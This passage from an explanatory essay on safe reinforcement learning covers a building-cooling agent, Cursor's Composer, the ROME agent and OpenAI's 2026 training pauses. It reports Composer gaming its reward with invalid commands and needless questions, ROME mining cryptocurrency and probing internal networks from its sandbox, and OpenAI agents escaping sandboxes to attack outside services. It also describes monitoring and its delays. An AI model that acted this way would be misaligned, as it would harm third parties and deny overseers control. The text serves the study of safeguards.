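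Papers often leave violations that happened before online training out of their totals. The C-HAC comparison lists no training collisions for methods that learned only from recorded driving, although the human drivers had 23 collisions while making the recordings. Recovery RL's scores exclude the collisions that its researchers caused on purpose. Leaving these out is reasonable if they happened in a simulator or did no damage. But if engineers make a real robot fall down the stairs 50 times to train a critic, and the robot then falls once during online training, the total should be 51 falls.

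## Agents trained online where mistakes have real effects

Most of the experiments so far took place in simulators or in laboratories where the researchers owned anything the agent might damage. But some agents already learn on equipment and software that other people depend on. Their developers usually combine several remedies, fixing some limits in advance and relying on learned predictions for others.

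### Cooling two buildings

*Chiller plants* cool many large buildings by chilling water and pumping it through them. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let an agent called BCOOLER run two such plants. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as target water temperatures. The agent earned more reward when the plant used less energy.

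The agent had to respect 83 limits. Engineers and building managers fixed 59 of them in advance, all on the settings themselves. The program considered only settings within these limits, so they worked like a prior shield and held from the first day. The other 24 applied to measurements that the settings would affect later, such as water temperatures and flow rates. To enforce those, the agent had to learn to predict the measurements.

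For each decision, the program sampled up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. A group of neural networks then predicted how each combination would affect energy use and the 24 measurements that had limits. For a measurement with an upper limit, the program added a multiple of the networks' disagreement to their average prediction, and discarded the combination if the total exceeded the limit. This made the program conservative at the start, like SOOPER.

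The researchers say they could not guarantee that the 24 learned limits would hold, because that depended on the predictions being right. They accepted this because small violations were tolerable. There were also two outer safeguards. The building's own control system checked each instruction and could change it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also reports that the agent handed control back to the old rule-based controller when none of its possible actions was safe.

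The project also shows how a warm start can fail without causing an accident. The researchers had less than a year of records from the old controller, which had kept many of its settings constant. A network could therefore predict those records well while ignoring the settings, and the early networks often did. Such a network gives a dangerous setting the same risk estimate as a safe one. The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the fault, so the researchers changed one setting at a time in the network's input and compared the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers when demand is low should use more energy than running one. These checks became the main test a new network had to pass. To improve performance on them further, the researchers trained only on the agent's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

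Writing the limits was difficult too. A building manager could easily recognise a situation that broke a rule, but could not list every rule beforehand. Some limits conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted settings. Others prohibited actions that the old controller took routinely, and the researchers worked with Trane, the building-management company, to relax them.

Each trial lasted three months, with the agent and the old controller in charge on alternate days. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It stayed within the learned limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. That rate is an average over a whole trial, so it does not show whether violations were more common in the first weeks. The researchers also had too little time to test the safeguards separately. Success depended partly on having five minutes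 between decisions and a proven controller ready to take over.

### A coding assistant that learns from its users

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, uses live reinforcement learning to update Composer, a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if its performance has not dropped significantly. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may encounter several versions in a day.

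Unlike a shield, which checks every action, these tests check only each version, so a fault they miss affects users until Cursor notices and corrects it. Users provide some protection because they direct the work and can reject an edit. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the updated model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. These figures measure usefulness, and a harmful action that nobody noticed would not affect them.

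Composer twice learned to exploit a gap in its reward during training. It uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands. The model learned to write invalid commands on hard tasks, because doing so avoided the bad score for a failed attempt. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the share of replies containing edits was falling and changed the reward.

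Both corrections came after the behaviour had appeared, as with a penalty weight that rises only after violations. This delay is acceptable when the model only asks an unnecessary question, but would be much less acceptable if it had learned to delete files.

### Unrequested mining during training

A *language-model agent* carries out a task over many steps by writing commands for tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, and reading the results. Developers usually train such agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that should contain any damage. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an open-source programming agent. Each task ran in its own sandbox with restricted network access.

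A firewall on Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, reported a burst of security violations, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred over several runs, and when the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mining, though it had not been told to do either and its tasks required neither.

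The reinforcement learning score measured only whether the agent completed its tasks, so it did not reveal the agent's misuse of the network and the processors. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the designers had measured J_R but not J_C. A penalty weight would therefore have stayed at zero, and a safety critic would have had no examples to learn from. The firewall worked because it had its own rules, which did not depend on anyone foreseeing what this agent would do.

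The team then grouped the incidents into types and built training tasks that hid similar hazards. In one kind of programming task, the agent could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. The team paired the tasks with examples of safe solutions and used them in later training. The agent therefore starts its next round with some training on the kinds of failure seen in the first.

The evidence does not support treating ROME as an example of an agent misbehaving before it has learned its constraints. The violations followed "no clear temporal pattern", so there is no sign that they peaked early. There is also no comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell whether training taught the behaviour or only gave the model opportunities for it. The incidents are good evidence of missing safeguards, because the sandbox did not confine the agent and the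 people training it had no measure of violations.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's coverage, reports that OpenAI had run these models without its usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox to contain them.

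OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened the isolation around programs that run model-written code, and designed its network so that one compromised program should not be enough to reach the internet. It also reduced programs' permanent privileges. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards.

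OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all training runs above a certain level of capability in which a model used tools. It had previously concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and left some of these runs unmonitored. Lightweight detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated systems. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

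OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first suspicious sign. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that time. The supervisors in the Atari experiments were much faster, judging each action before it took effect. Alert-based monitoring can shorten an incident, but preventing the first harmful action still depends on isolation and on what the model has learned.

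The new measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, an agent being tested on searching for information reached a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume only with additional safeguards and expected to have to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

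OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day suspension, and its most advanced models no longer have live internet access while they train (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). They use a stored copy of the web instead (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). The restriction will last until OpenAI considers its safeguards strong enough.

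OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, points out that models in development "may not yet have completed safety and alignment training". A model still in training may already be skilled with tools but lack some of the restraint that a finished model has usually learned, such as refusing some harmful requests and staying within its permissions. Developers therefore can't fully rely on the model's learned behaviour as a safeguard while it practises on thousands of tasks.

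### Learning limits from a penalty

The incidents at OpenAI and in the ROME project don't show how the rate of violations changes during training. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, measured this with a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks designed to make breaking a rule profitable. In one, the agent had to complete computing jobs, either on a local machine or by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the tools didn't enforce the limit. Extra requests got more work done and so earned more reward, though every task could be finished within the limit.

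Shen trained one version of the model on the task reward alone. For the other, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward for any attempt in which the agent broke a stated limit. The table gives the results of 48 attempts by each version under a tight allowance and 48 under a larger one. A work score of 1 means the agent did all the available work.

| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
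|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts completed within the tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with the larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward made the agent better at the task but much more likely to break the rule. Its gain with the larger allowance was legitimate because the extra requests were permitted. An engineer who looked only at the task scores would have seen steady progress. The agent trained with the penalty also improved on the original model with the larger allowance, while breaking the tight limit less than a third as often.

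A penalty λ makes obedience the better choice only if

λ > V_s − V_c,

where V_s is the best result available by breaking the rule and V_c is the best available within it. If these are 0.95 and 0.7, the penalty must be more than 0.25. Shen could check this because the tasks came with a known or calculable best result. An engineer training an agent on real software would have to guess how profitable the most profitable violation might be, which is the difficulty of choosing a fine in a new setting.

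The penalty is also the same for one violation as for fifty, so once the agent has broken the limit in an attempt, it has no incentive to avoid further violations. That does little harm when the limit is on the number of requests, but for an agent that could delete one file or a whole archive, the penalty should grow with the damage.

Violations became more common as training went on, even when few tasks rewarded them. Shen trained one version on a mixture of tasks in which the reward conflicted with the rule only a quarter of the time. On the computing task, it made profitable violations in 18.8 per cent of attempts at an intermediate stage and 97.9 per cent after 128 updates. In other experiments, violations appeared on tasks where the original model had shown none.

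The penalty was less effective when Shen applied it to a model that had already learned to break limits. Violations fell but did not disappear. Shperberg and colleagues' agent had similar trouble unlearning a route through the river after a limit tightened. Developers who can recognise violations therefore have good reason to penalise them from the first update.

The agent's training also carried over to different rules. Shen took the version trained with a penalty on resource limits and tested it on 32 new tasks in which the requirements changed midway. For example, a document's owner might revise the rule for checking it after the document had passed, so the agent had to obtain a new report before publishing. This version completed 89.1 per cent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for the version trained on task reward alone. Both did all the required work.

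These experiments used a model far smaller than those involved in OpenAI's incidents. Shen expects that stronger models may begin with fewer violations, but has not tested whether training increases their violations by as much. The penalty also needed a program that could recognise every violation. The people training ROME had no such program for cryptocurrency mining until they knew to look for it.

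### Which parts of the robot example still apply

The delivery robot was most dangerous at first because it knew nothing and moved at random. Before reinforcement learning, a language-model agent trains on a vast amount of text and often on many worked examples (about a million for ROME). Such an agent explores by writing slightly different, mostly sensible commands. A model that typed random characters would hardly ever produce a working command, let alone a harmful one.

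These agents often can't cause serious harm until they have learned certain skills, just as the simulated ant could not break a speed limit until it had learned to run. Many serious violations are therefore likely to occur in the middle or late stages of training, as they did in Shen's experiments, and won't necessarily peak at the start. The safeguard still has to be ready before the agent acquires the dangerous skill, but developers may not know when that will be.

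Constraints are also harder to write for an agent with a terminal. BCOOLER had only 12 settings, and its limits still took months of work. An agent with a terminal can write any command, and whether a command is harmful often depends on who has permitted it. In one pair of Shen's tasks that differed only in the allowance, the penalty-trained model made 9 outside requests under the smaller allowance and 17 under the larger one, without exceeding either. A cost function based only on the number of requests could not distinguish permitted use from misuse.

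Several of the mathematical guarantees depend on danger changing gradually as the action changes. SafeOpt, for example, estimates whether an untried speed is safe from the results at a similar speed. There is no obvious way to measure similarity between commands that reflects their danger, because changing a single character can redirect a command from a temporary folder to an entire disk. One could train a network to predict which commands are equally dangerous, but it would be another learned safeguard that needs examples and testing.

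Mistakes accumulate faster when many agents run at once. The system that trained ROME can run tens of thousands of sandboxes simultaneously, so a small risk per episode can add up within a single batch. By the time the policy can learn from the first accident, the other episodes are already under way or finished. When a robot makes one delivery at a time, its engineers have a chance to stop it after the first accident.

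Resetting an environment undoes only the changes made inside it. An agent can safely make destructive mistakes in a sandbox because developers can delete it and start again, but they can't reset another company's servers. Kahn reports that some of OpenAI's agents leaked private images belonging to ChatGPT users, and nobody can reliably recall an image once others may have copied it.

### Counterparts of the four remedies

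Each of the four remedies has a counterpart for language-model agents.

| Remedy | For the delivery robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | a critic trained on simulated falls | safety training before the agent practises with tools |
| Prior shield | a rule that limits speed near the stairs | isolation, and permission to use only what the task needs |
| Conservative start | treating the landing as dangerous until tests show otherwise | narrow access at first, widened as evidence accumulates |
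| Human intervention | a supervisor who can stop the robot | a person who approves risky actions |

Safety training before reinforcement learning gives the agent better habits from the first episode. OpenAI moved in this direction after July, when it began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training. But further training can change these early habits. In Shen's experiments, training on task reward taught the agent to break a limit even though its instructions stated that limit throughout. Developers therefore need to keep the safety objective throughout training, or use a monitor that the task reward does not train.

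Isolation and permissions come closest to a prior shield, since they block whole channels regardless of what the agent has learned. As with the shield that assumed a dry floor, this protection depends on the engineers having an accurate picture of the environment, including every route out of the sandbox. OpenAI's September incident happened because that picture was wrong. Isolation also cannot prevent the agent from misusing resources inside the sandbox. Even with every outside connection closed, ROME could have wasted its processors on useless calculations.

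An agent given narrow access at first might begin with a stored copy of the web, then get permission to read a few live sites, and only much later get permission to send anything. OpenAI's decision to continue smaller runs while its largest stayed on hold follows a similar principle. Each step requires substantial evidence. By the same rule as for blockers, 3,000 independent episodes without a violation are still consistent with about ten violations in the next 10,000. Good behaviour on a stored copy also does not establish how the agent will behave on live sites, where its actions have effects and people respond.

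Human approval works for a programmer watching a single coding assistant, but not for every action in a large training run. If 10,000 agents each act every ten seconds, they propose 1,000 actions a second. Reviewing them all would occupy 800 people continuously if each review took 0.8 seconds, the time it took to judge a frame of Pong, and a page of code takes longer. Developers can require approval only for actions such as contacting an outside system or deleting data. A fixed list of those actions will miss some dangerous ones, and a classifier that chooses which actions to send for approval has the same weakness as a learned blocker.

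A language-model agent often has a simpler fallback than a robot does, because developers can just stop the training run. Switching off a car's driving program on a motorway could cause a crash, and BCOOLER needed another controller to keep the building cool. Stopping a training run causes delay and costs money but usually harms nobody, so developers can do it on weak evidence. However, stopping the run does not undo anything the agent has already started elsewhere.

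### Live training or isolation

The strongest argument for training in the real environment is that simulations leave things out. Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, and a simulated user introduces errors that live training avoids. They also argue that real users expose cheating. In a simulation, an agent that exploits the scoring gets a higher score, but a real user who gets useless code complains. Complaints expose only the failures that users notice and object to. A user might be pleased, for example, with an agent that finished a job quickly by using somebody else's server.

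Live training also lets an agent adapt to changing conditions. In the cooling project, dirt and corrosion gradually made the chillers less efficient, and temperature sensors drifted until somebody recalibrated them. The researchers had no accurate simulator, so they retrained the agent every day on what had happened in the building.

The web changes constantly, so a stored copy used to train language-model agents goes out of date. *OpenAI přešla na trénink bez internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), a Czech news report, notes that people at AI laboratories had recently told the news site TechCrunch that developing models offline was almost unworkable. OpenAI's return to training suggests that they overestimated the difficulty, although the company acknowledges that its tighter security has brought great cost and delay. An agent trained offline also won't encounter the live web until later, perhaps after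 release. If it behaves differently there, isolation will only have postponed some of the violations. But by then the model will have finished its safety training, and developers can give it access to a few live systems at a time.

The case for isolation depends largely on who would be harmed. The building managers agreed to BCOOLER's trials, and Cursor's users can reject an edit, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's training. A company may reasonably risk its own equipment to make training more realistic, but it has much less justification for risking other people's equipment.

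Isolation can also make training more reliable. ROME's reinforcement learning excluded tasks that depended on outside services, which sometimes limited or blocked access and so made the reward unreliable. An agent could act correctly and still fail because a website refused the connection. A stored copy of the website responds the same way to the same action each time, which makes it easier to tell whether the agent has improved.

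The reasonable amount of live access therefore depends on what the agent can do with it. BCOOLER could change only 12 settings, within limits that held regardless of what it had learned, and a proven controller could take over. An agent that can write and run arbitrary code on the open internet has no comparable limits. Until developers can build them, the agent's early practice should take place in an environment where they can tolerate its failures, with live access granted only for particular tasks that a stored copy cannot support.
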